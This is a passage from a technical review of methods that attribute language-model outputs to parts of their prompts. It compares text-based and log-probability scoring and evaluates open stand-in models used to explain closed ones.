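*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) applies the procedure to single words or tokens. The method removes some of the prompt's tokens, generates a reply to the rest, and computes the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the new and original replies. TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that are common across texts, so it measures shared vocabulary more than shared meaning. A reply that uses synonyms therefore counts as a change. Naudot and colleagues compare embeddings instead.

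A token's score is the average similarity over the subsets that contain it minus the average over those that don't. The method always tries every prompt with exactly one token missing, then adds a random sample of other subsets. With no additional subsets, it ranks the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out. With all of them, the score is very nearly the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights every subset equally. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values don't necessarily add up to the difference in similarity between the full and the empty prompt.

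To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words got lower scores than the real ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. TokenSHAP did best, but random scores should show no difference on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's difference may be noise or a side effect of how the test works.

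*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) tested TokenSHAP by keeping only the highest-scoring words of a prompt and checking how similar the new reply was to the original. The paper's own method, ConceptX, matched or beat TokenSHAP on every model and dataset, and TokenSHAP often left out important content words. Because this test also uses text similarity, it can't detect influences that leave the text unchanged.

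gSMILE, which Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, introduced, is closer to LIME. It measures the change in the output by Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance that the words of one text have to travel in an embedding space to become the words of another. LIME's linear fit then turns these distances into scores for the tokens. An altered prompt at distance δ from the original gets the weight

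w = exp(−(δ/σ)²)

where σ controls how quickly the weight falls.

Dehghani and colleagues define the change in the output as a distance between the model's probability distributions over answers. But in the procedure they describe, the model generates one output per prompt, and they measure the distance between the words of the two texts. They also use random splits, like those in DBSA, to discard altered prompts whose distance could be due to chance. Because there is only one output per prompt, this test can detect a difference in wording but can't show whether the model's behaviour has shifted.

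They evaluated gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1, using several measures whose names are easy to misread:

- "Accuracy" is how well the scores pick out keywords that the researchers had marked as important in ten prompts. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.88. This is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.
- "Faithfulness" is the correlation between those results and the models' published benchmark accuracy. It reached 0.994, but with only three models even that isn't significant at the 5% level, and it doesn't test whether the scores predict what a model does when its prompt changes.
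- "Fidelity" is how well the linear function fits gSMILE's own distances. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", R² was about 0.7 for each model.
- "Stability" is the overlap between the most important tokens before and after adding an irrelevant token to the end of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1 it was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1.

Adding one irrelevant token changed a good part of the explanation, which is a reason for caution. Without the same stability test on log-probability attributions, it isn't clear how much of this instability comes from using text.

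Neither TokenSHAP nor gSMILE has a published comparison with log-probability attributions. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026), an extension of gSMILE, describes methods that regenerate text as resource-intensive and noisy. It instead keeps the original answer fixed, computes its probability with a smaller open model, and reports better results than gSMILE.

### How closely the rankings agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured agreement on two open models whose log-probabilities they could compute. DistilBART, with 306 million parameters, summarized 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset. Flan-T5-Large, with 770 million, answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. Both models decoded greedily, always choosing the most likely next token, so repeating a run would give the same text. Any disagreement between the rankings therefore comes from the measure,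 not from sampling noise.

MExGen first scores whole sentences and then splits the most important ones into smaller parts. For DistilBART it split up to three sentences into phrases, and for Flan-T5-Large it split one sentence into words. The experiments used two attribution algorithms, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes only a few parts at a time (at most three in these experiments) and uses about ten altered prompts per part instead of thousands. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing each part alone and together with one or two of its near neighbours.

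The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation between each text-based attribution and the log-probability attribution for the same answer.

| Text scalarizer | DistilBART on XSUM, C-LIME | DistilBART on XSUM, L-SHAP | Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, C-LIME | Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
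| Entailment log-odds | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Summarization variant | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Text scalarizers with one another | 0.68–0.95 | 0.63–0.93 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.77–0.89 |

The paper's main comparison uses C-LIME for DistilBART, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.58, and L-SHAP for Flan-T5-Large, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.47. The appendix adds the other two combinations, including the lowest values for SQuAD. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write in their introduction that some text scalarizers give explanations close to those from log-probabilities, which is a generous description because the correlations never exceed 0.58.

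In all four settings, the five text scalarizers agree with one another much more than with log-probability. This is expected, since they all score the same new answer. If removing a phrase leaves the text unchanged, all five miss any effect it had on the token probabilities. Similar rankings from BERTScore and embedding similarity are therefore little evidence that either matches the log-probability ranking.

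On XSUM, BARTScore has the lowest agreement with log-probability, even though its formula is the closest to S(x) and its auxiliary model is the same DistilBART model being explained. The only difference is that BARTScore gives the model the new summary, while the log-probability scalarizer gives it the altered article. A similar formula and the same model don't make up for the information about the article that is lost in the summary.

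Even measures that use the same model's internals can disagree with each other about as much. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used gradients to compute attributions for the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token. The rank correlation was 0.57 between the attributions for logit and log-probability, 0.62 between those for logit and probability, and 0.47 between those for log-probability and probability. A correlation of 0.58 is therefore not unusually low for two attributions that measure different things. The comparison is loose, though, because gradients behave differently from leave-one-out removals, for which log-probability and probability always rank the sentences identically.

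### What a correlation of 0.58 means for ten sentences

For a ranking of ten sentences, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / 990

where d is the number of places between a sentence's positions in the two rankings. A correlation of 0.58 corresponds to Σd² = 70. Very different rankings can have this value. The two invented ones below both do.

| Log-probability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
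|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based rank, example X | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Text-based rank, example Y | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

In X, the two most important sentences are in the right place and the other eight are in almost random order. In Y, the most important sentence has dropped to fifth, and only one of the top three is still in the top three. X would serve a user who reads only the first few sentences well, but Y would mislead them. The sentences are an average of 2.2 places out of position in X and 2.4 in Y, compared with 3.3 for random shuffling.

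Suppose a text-based attribution correctly identifies the most important of ten sentences, but the other nine tie because removing any one of them leaves the text unchanged. Its correlation with a log-probability ranking that has no ties is then 0.52. If small arbitrary differences instead put the nine in a random order, the correlation averages 0.27. If the top two sentences are ranked correctly and the other eight are in random order, it averages 0.49.

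Monteiro Paes and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between attributions, which gives more weight to large scores. On SQuAD, the cosine similarity between text-based and log-probability attributions is 0.77 to 0.86, although their rank correlation is only 0.37 to 0.47. Answers in SQuAD often depend on a few words of the paragraph, and the two kinds of attribution seem to agree on those words and disagree mainly about the order of the unimportant ones. On XSUM, the cosine similarity is lower, from 0.53 to 0.72, although the rank correlations are mostly higher, so more of the disagreement concerns parts with large scores.

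All these figures are averages over 1,000 examples, so the agreement for a single answer can be much better or worse.

### Faithfulness when the scalarizers don't match

Perturbation curves show whether the disagreement matters for predicting the model's behaviour. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the parts by score per token, so that long phrases had no advantage over short ones, and removed them in order until at least 20% of the text was gone. They then measured the change in the output with log-probability, BERTScore and the summarization variant, and used each measure to test attributions from all six scalarizers.

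Attributions generally scored best when tested with the scalarizer that produced them. This is expected, since an attribution that ranks sentences by their effect on BERTScore should do well on a test that measures drops in BERTScore. A text-only method can therefore look faithful in a text-only test and still miss changes in probability.

Only log-probability attributions did well under all three tests, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities whenever they are available. Among the text scalarizers, BERTScore came closest to log-probability when log-probability was the test. Embedding similarity was about as good, and the summarization variant was worse.

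Log-probability probably has the advantage because it captures effects that are too small to change the answer individually but can do so together. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.90 and two sentences each contribute 1.5 to the log-odds. Removing either one lowers the probability to 0.67, so the answer stays the same and text-based leave-one-out scores both sentences zero, as it would a sentence with no influence. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.31, and the answer becomes "no". A log-probability attribution ranks both sentences above the irrelevant ones, so they are removed early in the perturbation curve and the text changes as well. C-LIME detects some of these combined effects from text alone because it also tries prompts with two or three parts missing.

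The choice of attribution algorithm can matter more than access to probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which divides the prompt into spans of tokens and scores each span. They gave PartitionSHAP log-probabilities and at least as many queries as MExGen. MExGen's C-LIME with BERTScore still identified the most influential parts of the prompt better on both DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large when the explanations were evaluated by log-probability.

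For attributions whose scalarizer matches the test, the paper also reports the area under the curve, where larger is better. When both used log-probabilities, the areas for DistilBART on XSUM were 13.8 for L-SHAP, 13.6 for C-LIME, 13.1 for leave-one-out and 9.4 for PartitionSHAP. For Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD they were 61.1, 62.7, 60.2 and 58.8, in the same order. Leave-one-out therefore scored only slightly below L-SHAP and C-LIME. The paper gives no areas for mismatched scalarizers, so the size of the loss in faithfulness from using text can only be read from the plotted curves.

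### What practitioners judged more faithful

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 people which explanations they found better. The participants worked at a large technology company and described themselves as machine learning practitioners who use language models. They read XSUM news articles with DistilBART's summaries. Each article appeared in two versions side by side, with colours showing how much each part had influenced the summary. The colours were based on BERTScore in one version and log-probability in the other.

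| Judgment | BERTScore | Log-probability | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better explains how the model wrote the summary | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Preferred overall | 64% | 31% | 6% |

The result was similar for both attribution algorithms. With C-LIME, 54.5% of participants judged the BERTScore version more faithful, and with L-SHAP, 60.2% did. The 95% confidence interval for the combined figure is 50% to 65%. That width corresponds to 176 independent judgments, but 88 participants each made two, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The articles also came from a pool of only ten.

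The participants could not see what the model did when parts of the article were missing, so they could judge only whether the highlighted passages looked like a good explanation of the summary. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility, and their other ratings did not match the methods' measured faithfulness. They rated C-LIME significantly higher than L-SHAP, although the two had almost the same area under the perturbation curve. Their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although PartitionSHAP's area was about 30% smaller.

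Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that text-only access may in some cases work as well as access to logits. The study supports this for how convincing the explanations look, but not for how well they predict the model's behaviour, and the paper lists its reliance on perception as a limitation. Whether people's preference for BERTScore counts against using log-probability as the reference depends on what an explanation is for.

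### Evidence from newer models

DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large are tiny by current standards, and both predate 2025. DistilBART was built for summarization and can't hold a conversation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran MExGen on larger models but didn't compare scalarizers on them. They could get only text from Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B, and they couldn't reliably get log-probabilities from DeepSeek-V3.

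Granite-3.3-8B is the only larger model tested with both kinds of access, in a comparison with the models' own explanations. On XSUM, C-LIME had an area of 18.9 with log-probability and 15.4 with BARTScore. These numbers don't measure the fidelity gap, because each attribution was tested using its own scalarizer and the two tests have different units.

No published study appears to have repeated the scalarizer comparison on a newer model. Rezaee and colleagues come closest in their choice of models, using three instruction-tuned ones, including Llama-3.1-8B. But they treat all three as closed, so they have no log-probability attributions from the target model for comparison. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses commercial services that return log-probabilities and tests each attribution by both the drop in log-probability and the change in BERTScore. Because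 both tests score the same attribution, they don't measure how closely a text-based attribution matches one based on log-probabilities.

It is hard to predict whether the gap would be larger or smaller for current models. A model that assigns high probability to its short answers will repeat them after most removals, which produces more ties among the text-based scores. A model that writes long answers may reword them after every small change to the prompt, so even irrelevant sentences get a nonzero score.

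The comparison could be repeated with existing software. The *ICX360* toolkit (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) includes the current version of MExGen. It can explain the same open model using log-probabilities ("dark-grey-box" access) or text alone, and it works with models running on vLLM.

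## Using an open model in place of the closed one

An open stand-in provides exact log-probabilities, but they are its own rather than the closed model's. Researchers use stand-ins in two ways. In answer scoring, the closed model writes an answer once, and the open model computes how probable that same answer is as researchers remove parts of the prompt. In explanation transfer, the open model answers the altered prompts itself, and the user applies the resulting explanation to the closed model.

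### Scoring a fixed answer

Answer scoring is ordinary log-probability attribution, except that the probabilities in the formula for S(x) come from the stand-in. The answer y still comes from the closed model. For a 20-sentence prompt, answer scoring needs only one request to the closed model, while sampling needs thousands.

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested this on an open target model, whose own scores they could compute for comparison. Llama 3.1 70B answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and smaller Llama models scored its answers. The Pearson correlation with the 70B model's own leave-one-out scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion, though a few very influential sentences can dominate this measure. In prompts averaging 41 sentences, the 8B model's top ten also included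 85% of the sentences that stood out in the 70B model's own scores.

The smaller Llama models resemble the target in architecture and training data. A closed model usually has no open counterpart this similar to it. When Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B to score the Llama model's answers, the match became somewhat worse.

AttriBoT also compares its attributions with HotpotQA's human annotations of the sentences that support each answer. Its shortcuts, which include the small stand-ins, reduced agreement with these annotations less than agreement with the target's own scores. A test against human labels can therefore miss some of a stand-in's errors in approximating the target.

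*Sightline* (2026), a tool for tracing how data flows through applications built on language models, also runs an open model on a closed model's recorded prompt and output. It uses the open model's attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, instead of its token probabilities. The paper treats the match with the closed model's data flows as something to measure separately.

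### How RoPE-LIME works

Picov and Goru designed RoPE-LIME for closed models. In their experiments GPT-4o-mini writes the answer and Qwen-8B, an open model, scores it:

1. Query the closed model once and keep its answer.
2. Split the prompt into parts, such as words or sentences, and draw a set of altered prompts in which some parts are missing.
3. Run the stand-in on each altered prompt with the answer attached, and compute the answer's negative log-likelihood, which rises as the answer becomes less probable.
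4. Express the change from the original prompt as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.
5. Give more weight to altered prompts that are closer to the original.
6. Fit LIME's linear function to the divergences. A part's score is the absolute value of its coefficient, divided by the sum of all the absolute values.

The scores differ from an ordinary log-probability attribution, even for the stand-in, because of steps 4 and 6. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so it grows with any shift in the stand-in's predictions, whether the answer became more or less likely. Step 6 then discards the signs of the coefficients. As a result, a sentence that made the answer less likely can score as high as one the answer depended on.

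Step 5 uses gSMILE's weighting formula, with σ set to the median distance from the original prompt. An altered prompt at that distance gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02. RoPE-LIME measures distance with a relaxed version of Word Mover's Distance, in which each item simply moves to its nearest counterpart. The items are the stand-in's representations of the prompt's parts. These include rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates. Each pair k has a length r and an angle θ. Picov and Goru average both over all the tokens in a part, and define the distance between parts x and y by

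d(x, y)² = Σₖ [r̄ₖ(x) − r̄ₖ(y)]² + Σₖ [θ̄ₖ(x) − θ̄ₖ(y)]²

This distance is meant to stay stable when a removal shifts the positions of later words. As written, however, the formula ignores that angles wrap around, so it treats 179° and −179° as 358° apart instead of 2°. No experiment compares this distance with a simpler one, so it's unclear how much it contributes.

Picov and Goru introduce Sparse-K sampling to choose the altered prompts. It removes several parts at once and draws N = c · log K prompts, where c and K both depend on M, the number of parts. In their best configurations c equals M or M/2, so N grows slightly faster than M, although they describe the growth as logarithmic in M. For 11 sentences, the best configuration draws about 21 altered prompts, compared with 11 for leave-one-out.

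### RoPE-LIME's results

Picov and Goru checked the scores against the annotated supporting sentences in HotpotQA. F1 combines the share of selected sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that the method selects.

| Sentences in the prompt | Number of prompts | AUROC, Sparse-K | AUROC, leave-one-out | F1, Sparse-K | F1, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
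| 4–5 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Sparse-K beats leave-one-out in every group, but this baseline is suspiciously weak. Leave-one-out does no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) in three of the five groups, although AttriBoT's leave-one-out scores matched the same dataset's annotations well. Sparse-K also used more altered prompts than leave-one-out in most groups, and Picov and Goru chose its best configuration for each group using the same prompts on which they report results.

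The result for the longest prompts may be largely due to chance. Several configurations in the search have identical values of c and K, so they should perform about equally. One of them reached an F1 of 0.69, but its equivalents all ranked below third place, which had an F1 of only 0.40. Even the longest prompts here are probably much shorter than those in AttriBoT's tests, which averaged 41 sentences.

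The comparison with gSMILE used 50 MMLU questions. Picov and Goru labelled the five most influential words in each question by hand and gave both methods 60 altered prompts. RoPE-LIME reached an AUROC of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.51. gSMILE, which regenerated the text with GPT-4o-mini each time, reached 0.43 and 0.37. RoPE-LIME therefore outperformed gSMILE but did only slightly better than guessing. Picking five words at random from a ten-word question gives an average F1 of 0.5.

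Both tests rely on human labels, so they measure whether an open model can find text that people consider relevant. Picov and Goru did not rerun GPT-4o-mini without the highest-scoring sentences, which would have tested whether its answer depended on them.

### Screening a cheaper model

Explanation transfer gives access to probabilities and also saves money. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain models with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit. Both methods use 1,000 altered prompts per explanation. The study covers 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, two Llama 3.1 models and seven Qwen 2.5 models. The five that run on a single consumer graphics card serve as stand-ins, and the other seven are the targets.

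Before using a stand-in for a task, Liu, Yu and colleagues test it statistically. They draw prompts to which both models give the same answer. For each prompt they compute the fidelity of the stand-in's explanation and that of a direct explanation, meaning one made by running LIME or Kernel SHAP on the target itself. They then take the difference

d = q_stand-in − 0.9 · q_direct

where q is the fidelity. After each prompt, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the mean of d. If the whole interval lies above zero, the stand-in passes, and if it lies below zero, the stand-in fails. Otherwise they draw another prompt, up to a maximum of 50, and a stand-in without a clear result by then also fails.

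An open model that passes still needs to be checked on every new prompt. The user keeps the open model's explanation if its answer matches the closed model's, and otherwise pays for a direct explanation of the closed model.

The screening rarely accepted an inadequate stand-in. On average, 98.9% of those it accepted reached 90% of the direct explanation's fidelity, and the few exceptions averaged more than 89%. It was stricter than necessary with LIME, accepting only 76% to 80% of the adequate stand-ins, compared with 96% to 97% with Kernel SHAP.

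Checking the interval after every prompt makes it easier for a stand-in to pass by luck. If the differences are normally distributed with a known spread, a stand-in just below the threshold has roughly a 16% chance of passing at some point in 50 checks, compared with 2.5% in a single check. The high measured precision suggests few stand-ins were this close to the threshold.

Screening also requires the closed model's outputs for up to 50,000 altered prompts, which Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. The same outputs can be used to screen several candidate stand-ins, and the expense pays off for someone who needs explanations for thousands of similar prompts. But for a single answer, screening could cost 50 times as much as explaining the answer directly.

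### What the 90% figure compares

Liu, Yu and colleagues report over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. Their fidelity is a form of faithfulness, not agreement. LIME and Kernel SHAP each produce a linear function g that predicts a model's output for any altered prompt z. If f is the target model, then

fidelity = the share of altered prompts z for which g(z) and f(z) are the same answer

A direct explanation gets g from the target's outputs, and a stand-in explanation gets it from the stand-in's. Both are tested against the target's outputs. The 90% is the stand-in explanation's accuracy divided by the direct explanation's. For example, when GPT-4o judges the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, a direct LIME explanation predicts 91.7% of its answers and one from Qwen 2.5 7B predicts 89.6%, or 98% as many.

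This measure doesn't compare the scores that the two explanations assign, and it counts accuracy that requires no attribution. Suppose a target keeps its original answer for 85% of the altered prompts. An empty explanation, which scores every sentence zero and always predicts the original answer, is then right 85% of the time. If the direct explanation is right 92% of the time, the empty one has 92% of its fidelity (85/92) and would pass the screening. The published accuracies don't include this baseline, so it is hard to know how much of the 90% reflects the attributions.

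The MMLU results suggest that getting the original answer right matters a lot. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's answers to altered questions LIME predicted when Qwen 2.5 7B was used in place of GPT-4o.

| Subject | Direct explanation | Stand-in, all questions | Stand-in, only questions with matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 80.4% | 58.6% | 73.4% |
| Computer science | 82.6% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
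| Microeconomics | 89.7% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| Psychology | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.4% |
| World history | 96.8% | 82.7% | 85.2% |
| Average | 88.0% | 75.3% | 80.8% |

The stand-in reaches 92% of the direct explanation's accuracy on questions where the answers match, but only 86% on all questions. In world history, it stays at 88% even when the answers match. The direct figures cover all questions, so the comparison on matching answers slightly favours the stand-in if those questions are easier to explain.

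The direct explanations that serve as the reference also differ by task. For sentiment and multiple-choice questions, they use the answer-label probabilities returned by the GPT-4o and DeepSeek services. For Natural Questions, a set of questions with short free-text answers, they use the similarity between the embeddings of the new and original answers. Because this free-text reference is itself a text-based attribution, the Natural Questions result doesn't show how closely an open model's explanations match the log-probability attribution.

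The check for matching answers also seems to have rejected hardly any of the stand-in's answers on Natural Questions. With LIME and the best local stand-in, the total spending on GPT-4o, including screening, would have paid for direct explanations of only about eight of the 200 questions.

The 9.5% figure is GPT-4o's average cost over the three main tasks and both explanation methods, counting stand-ins run on the user's own hardware as free. With the cheapest accepted stand-ins at commercial prices, the average is 12.6%. The equivalent figure for GPT-4o mini, which is much cheaper to query directly, is 25%. The 2025 version of *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, which required 99% confidence in the screening, reported a headline cost of 11%.

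### Compressing prompts and removing poisoned examples

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations are useful in practice. In the first test, GPT-4o answered questions with the help of worked examples in its prompt. The researchers removed the examples with the lowest Kernel SHAP scores, as many as they could while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove the following shares:

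| Method | Examples removed |
|---|---|
| Random removal | 45.9% |
| LLMLingua, a prompt-compression method | 50.3% |
| AttnComp, a compression method based on attention | 50.6% |
| Stand-in's explanation | 55.4% |
| Direct explanation | 60.5% |

By the paper's measure, the open model's explanations achieve 91.3% of the compression that direct explanations achieve. Random removal achieves about three quarters of that compression, so the open model's explanations provide 65% of the improvement that direct explanations make over random removal.

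The second test added poisoned examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score.

| Dataset | Accuracy after random deletion | After using the stand-in's explanation | After using a direct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

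With poisoned examples, the open model achieves more than 90% of the improvement over random deletion. This task needs only the sign of each score, whereas compression depends on the order of the examples. Poisoned examples may also be an easy case for an open model because an example that misleads one model may mislead most others.

### Better imitation doesn't guarantee better attribution

Choosing the stand-in that behaves most like the target seems natural. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* on agents, models that act through tools such as a booking system. An auditor asks about one action, for example which policy governed it, and their method must find the step in the agent's history where the basis for the action first appeared. A small open model computes how sensitive its preference for the actual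 action over an alternative is to each token of the history. The method then gives more weight to tokens related to the auditor's question.

The agent in this experiment was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that could also serve as its own attributor. The researchers gave five models the agent's original requests and measured how closely each model's tool calls matched the recorded ones. They measured attribution quality by how high each model ranked the annotated source.

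Models that reproduced the agent's actions better did not consistently give better explanations, with either the gradient method or leave-one-out. With the gradient method, the 2- and 8-billion-parameter Granite models ranked the sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did, although they were much worse at reproducing the agent's actions.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues conclude that a stand-in need not imitate the agent. The result also raises a question about the benchmark, because Qwen3.5-9B's own gradients should have an advantage in finding the annotated sources if those sources drove the model. Gradients may work better in some models than in others. The benchmark may also reward finding relevant evidence, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution, more than finding what influenced the agent, which they call contributive attribution.

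In one of the method's errors, a customer-service agent changed an address using a ZIP code that first appeared at step 12 of its history and again at step 17. The annotated source is step 12, so the method's choice of step 17 counted as wrong, even though the agent may have copied the code from there. Later mentions of this kind made up 73.3% of the source errors on questions about where a value came from. The paper makes claims only about evidence in the visible history, not about causes inside the acting model.

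### What each design leaves unverified

An open model can assign a high probability to the closed model's answer for different reasons from those that led the closed model to write it. In an invented variant of the three-sentence example, the open model learned the fact in sentence A during training, so it can assign the answer a high probability without A in the prompt.

| Sentence removed | "Yes" in the closed model | Drop in log-probability | "Yes" in the stand-in | Drop in log-probability |
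|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | – |
| A | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

According to the stand-in's attribution, sentence B was decisive, but the closed model depended on sentence A. Answer scoring runs the closed model only on the full prompt, so the user gets no sign of the error. Scoring a larger number of altered prompts doesn't help, because it only measures the stand-in more precisely.

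Explanation transfer tests the closed model on altered prompts only during screening, and a stand-in passes or fails on the average quality of its explanations. If they are as good as direct ones for 80% of prompts and only 60% as good for the rest, the average is 92% and the stand-in passes. After screening, the only check on a new prompt is whether the two models give the same answer. In the example both answer "yes", so the check accepts the wrong explanation. Chlenski and colleagues found that models with the same answer often differ in which inputs mattered, and they advise measuring a stand-in's validity instead of assuming it.

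A few extra requests to the closed model can catch some of these errors. In the example, the closed model still answers "yes" when B is removed, so B may not be decisive. For longer prompts, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel use the stand-in only to shortlist sentences, which they then score with the target. A text-only user could do the same with repeated sampling. At 100 samples per version, a shortlist of ten from a 41-sentence prompt takes 1,100 requests instead of 4,200. But the shortlist leaves out any sentence that matters to the closed model but not to the stand-in. Even within the Llama family, 15% of the target's most influential sentences were missing from the 8B model's top ten.

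## How often open and closed models agree on which inputs mattered

A stand-in's explanation is useful only if the open model depends on roughly the same parts of the prompt as the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested this by computing leave-one-out attributions for eleven models and comparing the scores for every pair:

- Four Qwen 2.5 models (0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B ran on the researchers' own hardware.
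- Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick ran on a hosted service.
- GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on commercial services that return log-probabilities.

The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 models because they return no log-probabilities. Its results therefore show only the loss from changing the model, while a text-only user can also face a loss from having only text.

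Chlenski and colleagues could see only the 19 most likely tokens for each response from the six hosted models, so they count all six as closed. Three of the six are Llama models with public weights, so half of the 30 open-to-closed pairs involve no proprietary model.

### Agreement on answers and on inputs

In the main experiment, each BoolQ prompt contained instructions, a short passage and a true-or-false question. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, including the instructions and the question, and recorded the change in the log-odds between "true" and "false". A short list of top tokens is enough to calculate these log-odds. Agreement on attributions is the r² between two models' log-odds changes over 27,516 deletions from 3,270 prompts. Agreement on predictions is the r² between their log-odds for the unaltered prompts.

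They repeated the comparison for single-word deletions and on three other benchmarks. ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty, in which models judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In WinoGrande, models choose which of two options fills a blank, and in RACE they answer reading comprehension questions with four options. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

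| Benchmark | Coefficient | Predictions, all pairs | Attributions, all pairs | Predictions, open to closed | Attributions, open to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | r² | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, words | r² | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande | r² | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI, round 1 | RV | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.239 |
| ANLI, round 2 | RV | 0.443 | 0.265 | 0.410 | 0.203 |
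| ANLI, round 3 | RV | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| RACE | RV | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.751 | 0.314 |

With three or four possible answers, each prompt has several log-odds, one for every pair of answers. The RV coefficient extends r² to handle several values per prompt. It equals r² when each prompt has only one value, but otherwise the two are on different scales, so RACE's 0.334 doesn't show that models agree more on RACE than on WinoGrande.

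Models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons (55 pairs of models in seven settings). This was true of every pair on BoolQ. An r² of 0.404 (a correlation of 0.64) means that an open model's sentence scores explain about 40% of the variation in a typical closed model's scores.

The median agreement on attributions was 0.399 between two open models and almost the same between an open and a closed model. Models from the same family agreed only slightly more than models from different families, with medians of 0.489 and 0.439. Agreement varied far more between individual pairs. The two Llama 70B models reached 0.826, the best open-to-closed pair reached 0.555, and the worst pair reached only 0.031. Qwen 0.5B agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens.

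Agreement fell sharply when the researchers deleted single words. It fell just as much between open models, whose scores are exactly reproducible, so measurement noise doesn't explain the drop. Most single words have little effect on the answer, so models may agree on which sentence mattered but not on which words within it.

### The range between chance and repeatability

Two models can have similar scores without responding to a sentence's content. Deleting the question, for example, moves both models away from their answers, whatever the question was. To measure this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. After shuffling, the median r² was still 0.175, more than a third of the 0.451 observed without shuffling.

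Nearly all of this floor comes from deleting the question. For sentences of the passage alone, the same shuffle gives an agreement of only 0.017, while the observed agreement is 0.404 over all pairs and 0.365 for open-to-closed pairs. These passage-only figures better measure whether two models use the same evidence.

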